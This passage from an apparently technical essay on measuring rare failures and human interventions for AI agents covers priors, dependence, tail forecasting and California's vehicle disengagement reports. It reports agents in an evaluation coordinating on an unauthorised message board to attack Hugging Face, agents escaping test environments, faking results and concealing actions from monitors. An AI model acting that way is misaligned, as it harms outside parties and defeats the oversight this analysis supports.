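| Prior (a, b) | Reason for choosing it | Estimated rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | Every rate is equally plausible | 0.010% | 0.030% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | A common default, the Jeffreys prior | 0.005% | 0.019% |
| 4, 9,996 | An earlier agent failed in 4 of 10,000 runs | 0.020% | 0.039% |
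| 1, 99,999 | The developer expects 1 failure in 100,000 runs | 0.0009% | 0.0027% |

The first row reproduces the rule of three. The highest estimate is 22 times the lowest, entirely because of the prior. Even real failures may not correct a confident prior quickly. Updating the developer's prior on the full log of 100,000 runs and 40 failures would give an estimate of 0.02%, half the observed rate.

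The Jeffreys prior also appears in reports that aren't described as Bayesian. The OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares predicted and actual rates as ratios, which is impossible if one of them is zero. It therefore estimates the rate from K cases in N responses as (K + ½)/(N + 1). With no cases, this gives 0.5 per 100,000 for a sample of 100,000 responses and 5 per 100,000 for a sample of 10,000, a difference due entirely to sample size.

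Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to use prior knowledge without choosing a full distribution. The analyst makes one limited statement, such as "I am 90% confident that this agent fails in at most 1 run in 10,000", and then uses whichever prior fits the statement but gives the least favourable result. Suppose the company wants to show that the rate is at most r, here 1 in 2,500. Let θ be the 90% and ε the 1 in 10,000. The least favourable prior puts the 90% exactly at ε, the worst rate the statement allows, and the remaining 10% just above r, where a long clean record is least surprising. After n runs without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most r is

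θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − r)ⁿ]

This reaches 95% after about 2,500 runs, a third of the 7,500 that the rule of three requires. If the analyst were only 50% confident beforehand, it would take about 9,800 runs. (The two kinds of 95% don't mean quite the same thing, so the comparison is rough.)

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, proposed a version of the method for automated vehicles to address the enormous mileages needed to demonstrate safety. They argue that prior knowledge could help substantially if a vehicle's design gives strong reasons, before it reaches the road, to expect it to be safe. In a follow-up, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) found that even limited prior knowledge can support useful conservative claims. At the time,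 Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles. Without prior knowledge, that distance could not have shown a death rate below 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate, even if nobody had died.

The method is conservative about everything except the initial statement. If the 90% is too high, the result is too optimistic, and it's hard to say what would justify 90% for an agent built on a language model. Strict permissions might justify it. If the agent has no credentials for the live database, the company has good reason to expect few deletions there, and it can check that the agent lacks those credentials without waiting for failures.

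### One failure or 700

All these calculations assume that failures are independent. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They did so during ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit software vulnerabilities. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that should have been isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them communicated on the unauthorised message board mentioned earlier, and about 700 joined the attack. An analyst has to decide whether to count this as one serious failure or 700.

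The 700 were clearly not independent. One agent found a way to upload a malicious dataset to Hugging Face. Another reproduced it and posted the result, and hundreds then dropped other projects to join in. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined, though some may have taken part only briefly. The agents also shared a package server, and many had impossible tasks, so their behaviour might have been correlated even without the board.

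The apparent precision depends heavily on whether the 700 are counted as independent events or as one event. If they were independent, the exact 95% interval for the expected number in a repeat of the same evaluation would be 649 to 754. If there was one event, the interval for the expected number of such events is 0.03 to 5.6.

The count should be one when estimating how often OpenAI's evaluations lead to attacks on outside companies. The Decoder reported that METR had documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, and that list also counts incidents. The figure of 700 is more useful for planning how many transcripts someone must read afterwards.

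Whether the analyst counts runs or incidents also changes what counts as a prior intervention. Suppose an engineer had noticed one agent using the board two days before the attack and shut that agent down. The prior-intervention share would be 0% by run, because none of the 700 attacking runs would have had an earlier intervention, but 100% by incident. Counting by incident seems better here, because the engineer would have had a chance to discover the board and stop the whole attack.

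Dependence affects predictions too. If each of 1,200 agents has a 0.04% chance of a serious failure and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 38%. Bouke points out that without assuming independence, we know only that this chance lies between 0.04%, the chance for a single agent, and 48%, the sum of all the agents' chances.

### Adjusting for dependence

The usual correction is the design effect. For groups of m related observations,

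design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between observations in the same group. It is 0 if they are no more alike than observations from different groups, and 1 if they always agree. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative.

Suppose the 40 failures in the invented log came from ten incidents with four failed runs each. In three incidents all four runs had a prior intervention, and in the other seven none did. Then ρ is 1, the design effect is 4, and the effective sample size is 10. The share is still 30%, but the exact interval, now calculated for 3 of 10, widens from 17–47% to 7–65%.

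When groups differ in size, using the average group size for m can make the effective sample size look much too large. If a log held one incident with 700 failed runs and 39 incidents with one each, the average incident would have about 18 failed runs. With ρ at 1, using that average would give an effective sample size of 40. But nearly all the failed runs belong to the large incident, so the average failed run is in an incident with 663 failed runs. Using 663 for m gives an effective sample size of 1.1. A share calculated over failed runs would then depend almost entirely on whether someone intervened before that one incident. An analyst can avoid this by giving every incident equal weight, but the result estimates the share of incidents rather than the share of failed runs.

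Resampling by incident avoids having to estimate ρ. The analyst randomly draws as many incidents as the log contains, with replacement, and includes all the runs from each incident every time it is drawn. The analyst recalculates the share, repeats this several thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results. For a failure rate, the draw must also include groups of runs without failures, such as batches launched together.

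The method works poorly with few incidents. For the ten above, it gives an interval of about 0% to 60%, although a true share of 0% is impossible when three incidents had a prior intervention. If none of the ten had one, every resample would give 0% and the interval would have no width, whereas the exact interval would extend to 31%.

### Reading every failure and a sample of the rest

Sometimes an analyst has to read a run to find out whether anyone intervened, for example when users type their objections as ordinary messages. Reading 100,000 runs at ten minutes each would take almost 17,000 hours. With case-control sampling, the analyst reads every run that had a failure but only a random sample of the others.

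Suppose the analyst reads all 40 failed runs and 2,000 (2.0%) of the other 99,960. About 100 of those 2,000 will have an intervention. Dividing 100 by 2.0% gives an estimate of 5,000 interventions in runs without a failure. Adding the 15 interventions in failed runs barely changes the total, so the post-intervention failure rate is 12 divided by about 5,000, or 0.24%, as in the full log.

Without the correction, the rate would seem to be 12 of 115, or 10%. The prior-intervention share needs no correction because it uses only failures, and the analyst has read all of them. The odds ratio needs none either, because the sampling fraction cancels out.

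Sampling 2,000 comparison runs loses very little precision. With the full log, the post-intervention failure rate has a relative standard error of about 29%, nearly all of it from having only 12 failures. Sampling raises this to 30% and cuts the reading to 340 hours. With only 200 comparison runs, the standard error would be 42%.

This design requires knowing which runs failed. If the failures are hidden among unread runs, the analyst can sample more heavily where failures seem likely. Williams and colleagues suggest this for failures that occur once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss. The estimate is least certain where failures seem unlikely. Suppose software flags 100,000 of 10 million conversations, and reviewers find 8 failures among them. The reviewers also read 10,000 of the 9.9 million unflagged conversations and find none.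 By the rule of three, there could still be nearly 3,000 failures among the unflagged conversations.

### Forecasting from a small sample to deployment

A language model's answers vary, so a prompt that produced a harmless answer once might produce a harmful one on the thousandth try. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this variation to estimate risk from tests without any failures. A prompt's elicitation probability is the paper's term for the chance that the prompt produces the behaviour being studied. Two prompts may both seem safe even though one has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other 1 in a billion. The highest elicitation probabilities in a small test indicate how high they will get in a much larger deployment.

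The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for the riskiest prompts this score should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

In an invented example, the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If the score follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by a third of its current value each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

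| Number of prompts | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test and deployment sizes, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

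The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least three on average. Most of these large misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was under 0.02, but tiny probabilities matter when a model answers billions of prompts.

The test and deployment prompts came from the same source, so the results don't show what happens when users start asking for different things. In most of the experiments, the elicitation probability was only the probability of one specific harmful sentence, so a model that gave the same instructions in other words would have seemed safer than it was.

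Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) address the second problem in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers common, had another model judge the answers, and then used importance sampling to correct for the alteration. Their results matched those of ordinary repeated sampling but required only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. They then used estimates for 30% of a set of 7,725 prompts to predict the worst risks in the other 70%, with good agreement.

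They also found that rewording a prompt can greatly change the risk of a harmful answer. For Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, that risk rose from about one in a million to 19% when another model rephrased one question about spreading xenophobia. A test set with only one wording of each request could therefore miss most of the risk.

Reichherzer and colleagues use a similar idea for failures that safety training has made rare. They reverse the effect of the training until failures are common, measure the failure rate, and extrapolate back to the trained model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, for rates as low as about 1 in 100,000. Both methods need access to the model's internals or its full output probabilities, which most companies that use agents don't have. The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier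 and colleagues, 2026) instead samples from the unaltered model and puts more effort into partly written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure, but it also relies on the model's internal signals.

Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next response. Their predicted rates of misbehaviour correlated strongly with the rates after release (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, with 1.7 cases per 100,000 predicted and 35.2 observed. In those cases the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which a larger sample would not have fixed.

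None of these methods forecasts how often an intervention comes before a failure. Angell and colleagues tested single prompts and suggest extending their method to longer conversations with a simulated user who responds to the model. To estimate a prior-intervention share, the simulated user would have to refuse and interrupt as real users do shortly before a serious failure. A company with 12 real examples would have little data to check whether it does.

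## Near misses and interventions as substitutes for serious failures

A company with very few serious failures in its log may still have thousands of interventions. It could count those instead and treat a fall in interventions as a sign that serious failures are falling too. California's regulator collected intervention counts from automated vehicles for more than a decade, then stopped in 2026.

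### From fewer interventions to fewer failures

In the invented log of 100,000 runs, people intervened 5,000 times and 40 runs had a serious failure, or 125 interventions for each failure. If a new version of the agent needs half as many interventions and the ratio is still 125, serious failures should have halved too. The company could detect the drop in interventions within 10,000 runs, when it would expect 250 instead of 500, a difference far too large to be chance. Over the same runs it would expect two serious failures instead of four, a difference that could easily be chance.

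This argument assumes that people intervene at a constant threshold, that the ratio of interventions to failures is stable, and that the way interventions are recorded does not change.

The threshold for intervening is unlikely to stay constant, because people who trust an agent more tend to step in later. If users of the new version are less watchful, interventions could halve without any improvement in the agent. Serious failures might then rise, because some of the interventions users no longer make would have prevented one. The number of interventions can also rise for reasons unrelated to danger. For example, experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often than newcomers but approve fewer actions in advance.

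Drivers' judgment matters just as much on the road. Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021), in *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*, analysed 14,282 disengagement reports from California and found that test drivers started more than 80% of the disengagements. One Uber report from 2018 gives the cause only as "Precautionary Takeover or Operator Discretion". The researchers had removed very short descriptions and many repeated entries from Apple and Uber, so the share started by drivers may differ across all reports.

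The ratio of interventions to failures can change even if people's threshold for intervening doesn't. Suppose 3,000 of the 5,000 interventions happened because the agent was slow, and the new, faster version eliminates 2,500 of them. Interventions halve, but the company still has 40 serious failures, so the ratio falls from 125 to 62.5. In the data that Banerjee and colleagues studied, the ratio of disengagements to crashes differed about thirtyfold between two vehicle companies, Waymo and Delphi.

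Recording practices also change over time. Zhang and colleagues found that manufacturers used their own formats for disengagement reports until 2017, before the state introduced a standard template and, later, combined spreadsheets. A comparison of 2016 with 2019 would therefore partly reflect the change in reporting format. In software, a company that starts logging refused approvals as well as interruptions could see its recorded intervention rate jump immediately.

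Intervention counts can still be useful within one fleet and under one policy. If the same people supervise the same tasks with the same instructions and logging software, a change in the intervention rate probably reflects a change in the agent's behavior. An engineer who sees takeovers double the day after an update should investigate. A slow decline is weaker evidence, because users' trust can grow over months and lead them to intervene less, even if the written policy stays the same.

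A company can compare old and new versions of an agent more fairly by assigning them to users at random, without telling users which version they have. This keeps users' threshold for intervening and the way interventions are recorded similar for both versions, but the ratio of interventions to serious failures can still change. To keep the ratio stable, reviewers who don't know the version could read a sample of interventions and count only those that stopped a dangerous action.

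### California's disengagement reports

From 2014, California required companies to file yearly disengagement reports listing how far their test vehicles had driven themselves, when they disengaged and why. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, the legal definition of a disengagement covered cases where the technology had detected a failure or where safety required someone to deactivate it. If a test driver was on board, the second case meant taking immediate manual control.

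The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later described the same rule more broadly, saying it covered any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. Even with identical vehicles and drivers, a company that followed the narrower wording would have reported fewer disengagements than one that followed the broader wording.

The California DMV warned in its February 2026 press release, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles*, that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports left out simulations, driving on private roads or in other states, and systems that a driver must supervise constantly. They also left out driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs to offer a commercial service.

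Excluding miles driven under a deployment permit can distort the trend in even a single company's disengagement rate. If a company moves its easiest routes into commercial service, only the harder ones remain in testing, so its rate can rise even though the vehicles haven't got worse. Test vehicles covered about 9 million miles in the year to November 2025. Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, and the reports omit any of those miles driven under a deployment permit.

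### The measures that replaced them

California dropped the disengagement reports when it adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The department accepted industry commenters' argument that, of the available measures, disengagements have the "least direct nexus with safety", because drivers often take over for discretionary or routine reasons.

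Companies had an interest in that outcome, since a public count of takeovers encourages people to rank them. But they fairly object that the threshold for taking over varies and that many takeovers have little to do with danger.

| New measure | What counts | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation keeps the system from driving reliably | Testing and deployment |
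| Immobilisation | A driverless vehicle stops in a traffic lane, can't continue, and needs retrieval or a human driver, on the scene or remote | Driverless testing and deployment |
| Hard braking | The vehicle slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking at over 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Testing |
| Miles travelled | Distance driven in autonomous mode | Testing and deployment |

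Companies must also report crashes under either kind of permit, in the format that the federal government uses.

The first measure still counts interventions, but only those prompted by a malfunction, and it still depends on the company's judgment of whether one occurred. The definition, as the California State Assembly gives it, covers malfunctions that prevent the system from driving reliably "on a sustained basis". If a driver takes over because the vehicle has misjudged one cyclist, a company might decide that nothing had malfunctioned. The new reports could then omit some of the takeovers that matter most. Zhang and colleagues attributed more than 75% of disengagements to errors in how the vehicle's system perceived its surroundings, located itself, or planned or controlled its movements, so how companies classify such errors could greatly change the count.

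Hard braking doesn't have this problem, because sensors measure it against a fixed threshold. It is relevant to safety because a vehicle that brakes hard without good reason may be hit from behind, and 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. But hard braking can also be the right response, such as when a child runs into the road. The DMV raised this concern when it narrowed the threshold to avoid too many reports of "benign safety maneuvers". The ratio of hard braking to crashes can therefore still vary, even though a fixed threshold makes the count consistent.

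Interventions also affect the number of braking events. Only braking in autonomous mode counts, so a cautious driver who takes over early may prevent an event that a less cautious driver would have allowed. Two fleets with identical software could therefore report different amounts of hard braking.

The new reports cover immobilisations, which the DMV had previously learned of only from social media and news reports. Some immobilisations are weak evidence of how well a vehicle drives. In 2023, for example, activists stopped vehicles by putting traffic cones on their hoods, and in December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic signals and left Waymo vehicles stopped on the roads. The new reports record whether several of a company's vehicles stopped at once, which will help analysts avoid counting one power cut as dozens of independent failures.

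### Accident precursor analysis

A simple count of interventions gives the same weight to stopping a slow search and stopping the deletion of a customer database. In accident precursor analysis, analysts instead estimate how likely each event was to become an accident, given the safeguards that remained.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run a programme of this kind since 1979. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, staff rank events at nuclear plants by the probability of reactor core damage given the event, or by how much the event increased that probability. A degraded condition counts as a precursor if it increased the probability by at least one in a million. One event the NRC lists for 2024 is the failure of an electrical part that would have kept emergency diesel generators at the Susquehanna plant from working. The NRC published its *Accident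 Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* in June 2026.

When an accident would require every remaining safeguard to fail, the calculation is a product:

P(serious failure, given the event) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × …

Each p is the probability that one safeguard fails, given the event and the failure of the safeguards before it.

Suppose a company defines a serious failure as permanent loss of customer data. A coding agent proposes to delete a table of live customer records. A misconfigured permission rule fails to block the command, but the user reads the request and refuses.

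| Safeguard | What happened | Probability of failure used |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rule | Failed | 1 |
| User's review of the request | Worked | 0.2 |
| Database's limit on bulk deletions | Not needed | 0.1 |
| Backup | Not needed | 0.05 |

The product is 0.001, so one in 1,000 such events would end in permanent loss. The user's review has a 0.2 probability of failing, even though this user refused the request, because another user, or the same one in a hurry, might have approved it. If a user stopped a slow script that could only read data, the probability of a serious failure would be close to zero. The company can add up these probabilities over a month to get an expected number of serious failures. In that total, one refused deletion counts for more than hundreds of harmless interruptions.

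The safeguards may not fail independently. Suppose a label wrongly identifies the live table as a test copy. The user is then more likely to approve the deletion, and if the database uses the same label, it may not apply its limit either. If the limit fails 80% of the time when the user has been misled, the product rises from 0.001 to 0.008.

A faulty safeguard can also count as a precursor even if nothing has tested it. Suppose the permission rule was misconfigured for a month, and the agent proposes a deletion like this once every two months on average. A working rule would have stopped 99% of these deletions. The misconfiguration raises the probability of permanent loss by about 0.5 × 0.001 × 0.99, or 0.0005. This applies even if the agent made no dangerous proposal that month, in which case an intervention count would not include the fault.

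A crash in California shows why the safeguards that remain after a fault matter more than the size of the fault. In October 2021, a small rounding discrepancy made the software in a Pony.ai test vehicle shut down, according to a report quoted by the California State Assembly. The vehicle hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds. On an empty road, the same shutdown might have harmed nobody and added one disengagement to a yearly total. An analyst looking for precursors would still have rated the shutdown as dangerous, because it left so little time to react.

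With software agents, the main difficulty is estimating the probabilities accurately. Engineers can start a diesel generator repeatedly to see how often it fails. A company could test its backups the same way, and insert fake dangerous requests to see how often users approve them, though users who expect such tests may read more carefully than usual. The analysis also covers only routes to failure that someone has thought of. If an agent responds to a refusal by finding another way to delete the table, the safeguards in this example may not apply to its next attempt.

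### Extrapolating from near misses

A near miss is an event that came close to a serious failure by a stated measure without becoming one. Traffic researchers often use time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out that counting near misses doesn't by itself show how likely a crash is. Extreme value theory estimates that likelihood from how quickly near misses become rarer as they get more severe.

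In the peaks-over-threshold method, the analyst chooses a high threshold of severity and fits a curve, called a generalised Pareto distribution, to the events above it. The probability that an event exceeds the threshold by more than a distance y is

P = ζ × (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here ζ is the share of events above the threshold. The scale σ controls how spread out the excesses are, and the shape ξ controls how quickly the tail thins out. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes ζ × e^(−y/σ). Setting y to the distance between the threshold and a serious failure gives the probability of a serious failure.

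Suppose an agent sometimes deletes live records by mistake, and the company measures severity by the natural logarithm of the number deleted. In 1% of runs the agent deletes more than 100 records. The company counts a loss of about 14,800 records as a serious failure. That is 148 times the 100-record threshold, or 5 units above it on the log scale, because e⁵ is about 148. With σ at 1, the estimated probability of a serious failure depends heavily on the shape parameter.

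| Shape (ξ) | Probability of a serious failure | Expected in 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.001% | 1 |
| 0 | 0.007% | 7 |
| 0.1 | 0.017% | 17 |
| 0.2 | 0.031% | 31 |

A shape of zero here means that deletions ten times as large are ten times as rare. A positive shape makes large deletions more common than this. A negative shape gives the distribution an upper limit. At −0.2 that limit is exactly 14,800 records, so the model gives any larger deletion a probability of zero.

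Estimating the shape takes many near misses. With 100 events above the threshold and a true shape of zero, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.1, so its 95% interval covers roughly the whole table. Errors in the estimated scale tend to be in the opposite direction and partly offset errors in the shape, but a company with 100 near misses still couldn't tell whether to expect almost no serious failures or dozens.

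The choice of threshold adds more uncertainty. A low threshold includes ordinary events that may follow a different pattern from the extremes, while a high one leaves few events to fit the model to. Liu (2025) warns in *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation in peak over threshold* that choosing the threshold subjectively can bias the result, and instead estimates it from the data along with the rest of the model.

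### Predicted and observed crashes

*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) tested the method at five junctions in Leeds. It simulated an hour of traffic at each junction five times, using a machine-learning model trained on over 1,000 hours of real traffic. It then fitted a curve to the shortest times to collision, extended the curve to zero, where a crash happens, and compared the predicted crashes per year with police records for 2021 to 2023.

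All five predictions fell within the 95% intervals for the observed rates when the researchers fitted each simulated hour separately and averaged the results, but only three did when they pooled the five hours before fitting. At one junction, which had one crash a year, pooling lowered the prediction from 1.79 to 0.01 crashes a year. This is worrying because more data should normally make an estimate more reliable. The pooled fit had a negative shape parameter, and its upper limit was only just beyond the point of collision, where tiny changes in the fit can greatly change the prediction.

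Even five out of five is a weaker result than it sounds, because the junctions had only 17 crashes in total over three years. For the junction with one crash, the interval is 0.01 to 1.86 crashes a year, so a prediction could be off by a factor of 30 and still count as correct.

The annual totals are also open to question. The researchers' formula multiplies the chance that one extreme conflict becomes a crash by the number of observation periods in a year. As printed, it leaves out the number of extreme conflicts in each period, and including that number would probably raise the predictions. But the formula also treats every hour of the year as equally busy as the morning peak, which would make the predictions too high.

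Counting the simulated crashes directly worked far worse, giving 47,304 crashes a year at one junction where the real figure was 2.67. Liu and colleagues suggest this happened because the model's training data contained many near misses but hardly any crashes. Simulated users trained on ordinary agent logs could have the same weakness.

The preprint *Trajectory-based real-time pedestrian crash prediction at intersections* (Anowar, Haque and colleagues, 2025) compared predictions with 36 crashes at nine junctions in Dhaka, using a related method that fits the most extreme near miss in each traffic-light cycle. Two of its seven models fitted the near misses almost equally well (scores of 7,062 and 7,064, where lower is better), but one predicted 41 crashes and the other 566. A good fit to near misses is therefore poor evidence that a model will predict failures well.

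The prediction of 41 also relied on a correction. With the standard formula, the same model predicted 388,392 crashes, because pedestrians in Dhaka routinely cross through small gaps in traffic. The researchers subtracted this habitual level of risk using a cut-off they chose, which they advise others to recalibrate elsewhere. That choice may partly explain the close match. Users of software agents may also get used to approving risky commands, and a formula that worked for cautious users could then give very inaccurate predictions.

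An analyst who has observed no failures can still partly check an extrapolation by predicting the number of very severe near misses from milder ones and comparing it with the number observed. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) did this with data from Waymo's sensors, because it had no crashes to compare with. The model predicted too many of the most severe near misses and too few of the milder ones. Failing this test is a good reason to distrust the extrapolation to crashes, though passing it wouldn't prove the extrapolation right.

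Analysts also can't assume that a tail shape estimated in one place applies in another. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) found that the tail for near misses at urban junctions had an upper limit, but its shape varied from junction to junction. Agents that do different kinds of work may differ at least as much.

### A severity scale for software agents

Time to collision suits this method because it is continuous and equals exactly zero at a crash. A software agent would need a scale with the same properties, with values that can be logged for every run, no matter who or what ended it. The scale would also have to rise gradually, so that moderately bad events show how the worst ones arise. Several candidates meet some of these conditions.

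| Possible scale | Point of serious failure | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Live records deleted without a backup | A set number of records | One command can delete everything |
| Money spent or transferred | A set amount | Spending limits cut off the tail |
| Time left before an irreversible action | Zero | Time spent waiting for approval says little about danger |
| Probability that all remaining safeguards fail | One | It depends on the analyst's estimates |

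The first problem, that small and large failures may have different causes, is probably the most serious. An agent that deletes 50 records by mistake may have a faulty filter, while one that deletes the whole database may have used the wrong credentials. If so, the small deletions are little help in predicting the large ones, even if a curve fits the small ones well. The Cursor agent that deleted a production database and its backups in nine seconds didn't have a series of increasingly severe near misses first.

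Interventions also distort the recorded severity of failures. If a user stops a deletion after 400 records, the log shows a severity of 400, although the agent might have deleted 20,000. Treating 400 as the final figure would make the tail of the severity distribution look too thin. Marking the value as censored wouldn't fully correct this, because users tend to stop the riskiest runs.

A company should therefore use a separate scale for each kind of harm, and fit a tail only where the harm varies in size, as with overspending. Precursor analysis is better suited to all-or-nothing failures, such as publishing a password, because it needs only a list of safeguards and a reasonable estimate of how often each one fails.

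## Interventions and failures missing from the log

The estimates so far were calculated as if the log were complete. They include the prior-intervention share of 30% (12 of 40 failures) and the post-intervention failure rate of 0.24% (12 of 5,000 interventions), both from the invented log of 100,000 runs. Real logs omit some interventions and some failures, and the resulting error in the estimates depends on which records are missing as well as how many.

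### How records go missing

| What happened | What the agent's log shows |
|---|---|
| A user corrects the agent's code in a separate editor | Nothing, or a file that changed between two steps |
| A user closes the window because the agent is going wrong | An ordinary end of the run |
| A reviewer at a customer's company rejects the agent's output | A completed run |
| A user stops the agent, but the clocks disagree | An intervention on the wrong side of the failure |
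| A failure comes to light months later | A successful run |

People probably often correct an agent's work outside the tool. Anthropic reports that some users interrupt Claude Code to take the next step themselves, such as testing, deploying or committing code. If they find and fix a mistake while doing so, the agent's log may contain the interruption but not the correction. Anthropic also warns that an agent that seems to work alone in its API data may have human reviewers downstream whom it can't see.

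Merging logs that use different time zones can reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose an Australian server records a failure at 04:30 local time on 19 June, and a user stops the agent three hours later. The developer's log uses Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), so it records the stop at 21:30 on 18 June. An analyst who merges the two logs without converting the times will wrongly place the intervention seven hours before the failure.

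### When omission depends on the outcome

Suppose the log misses half of all interventions, whether or not a serious failure follows. The true number of interventions is then about 10,000, and a serious failure followed 24 of them. The post-intervention failure rate is still 0.24%, because the omissions halve both the number of interventions and the number followed by a failure. But the true prior-intervention share is 60% (24 of 40), twice the share calculated from the log, because the log has all 40 failures and only half of the interventions before them.

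Whether an intervention is recorded often depends on how the run ended. After an agent deletes a database, investigators read the chat messages, interview the user and find the correction she made in another program. Nobody does this for a run that ended well. If half the interventions in runs without a failure went unrecorded, the true total would be 9,985 interventions, and the post-intervention failure rate would fall from 0.24% to 0.12%. A serious failure would then be about four times, rather than nine times, as likely after an intervention as in a run without one. The prior-intervention share would stay at 30%.

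Interventions can also be missing from the logs of runs that failed. The failure may have destroyed the evidence, or a user who fears blame may not mention having seen a problem earlier. If 5 of the 25 failures with no recorded intervention did have an earlier one, the share of failures preceded by an intervention rises from 30% to 42.5%.

| Interventions missing from the log | Intervention-first probability | Prior-intervention share | Post-intervention failure rate |
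|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 30% | 0.24% |
| Half of all interventions | 10.0% | 60% | 0.24% |
| Half of those in runs without a failure | 10.0% | 30% | 0.12% |
| Those before 5 of the 25 failures | 5.0% | 42.5% | 0.34% |
| Both of the last two groups | 10.0% | 42.5% | 0.17% |

Published incident reports are an extreme case of recording that depends on the outcome. According to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* and Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack describes earlier steps its staff took to restrict the agents. Similar steps that were not followed by an attack would be unlikely to appear in such a report. Bouke's audit of 22 incident reports found the same gap for agents' attempts. None of the reports gives the number of out-of-scope attempts before the one that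 succeeded, or the number that a barrier blocked.

An agent may also conceal what it does. Bouke points out that concealment makes the estimated hazards of attempts and of out-of-scope effects too low. Concealment also lets a run continue when a monitor would otherwise have ended it.

### Correction by known recording rates

Let r₁ be the share of interventions that reach the log when a serious failure follows, and r₀ the share that reach it otherwise. Because failures follow so few interventions, approximately:

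- true prior-intervention share = logged share / r₁
- true post-intervention failure rate = logged rate × r₀ / r₁

If the recording rates r₁ and r₀ were 90% and 50%, the share would be 33% instead of 30%, and the rate would be 0.13% instead of 0.24%. This assumes that the log contains every serious failure and that the recording rates are right.

A company could estimate r₀ by recording users' screens in a random sample of runs, with their consent, or by planting test interventions and counting how many reach the log. If the recordings show 20 interventions and the log has 10 of them, the exact 95% interval for r₀ is 27% to 73%, so the number of interventions in runs without a failure could be anywhere from 6,800 to 18,300. With 100 of 200 in the log, the range narrows to between 8,700 and 11,600. Random sampling won't work for r₁, because almost none of the sampled runs would contain a serious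 failure, so it is better to investigate all 40 failed runs.

### Correction for misclassification

Software that searches transcripts for interventions also makes false alarms. If it flags a share s of the runs with an intervention and a share f of the runs without one, then the share of runs it flags is

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

where p is the true share of runs with an intervention. Rearranging gives

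p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the software flags 5,450 of the 100,000 runs, and tests on hand-labelled runs show that s is 90% and f is 1%. The true share is then (5.45% − 1%) / 89%, or 5.0%.

Anthropic's estimate that 73% of tool calls had a human in the loop needs this kind of correction. When Claude classified a call as having no human involved, it was nearly always right, so s must be close to 100%. But Claude also classified some calls as having a human involved when they had none, so Anthropic treats its estimate as an upper bound. If f were 20%, the true share would be 66%, and if f were 50%, it would be 46%.

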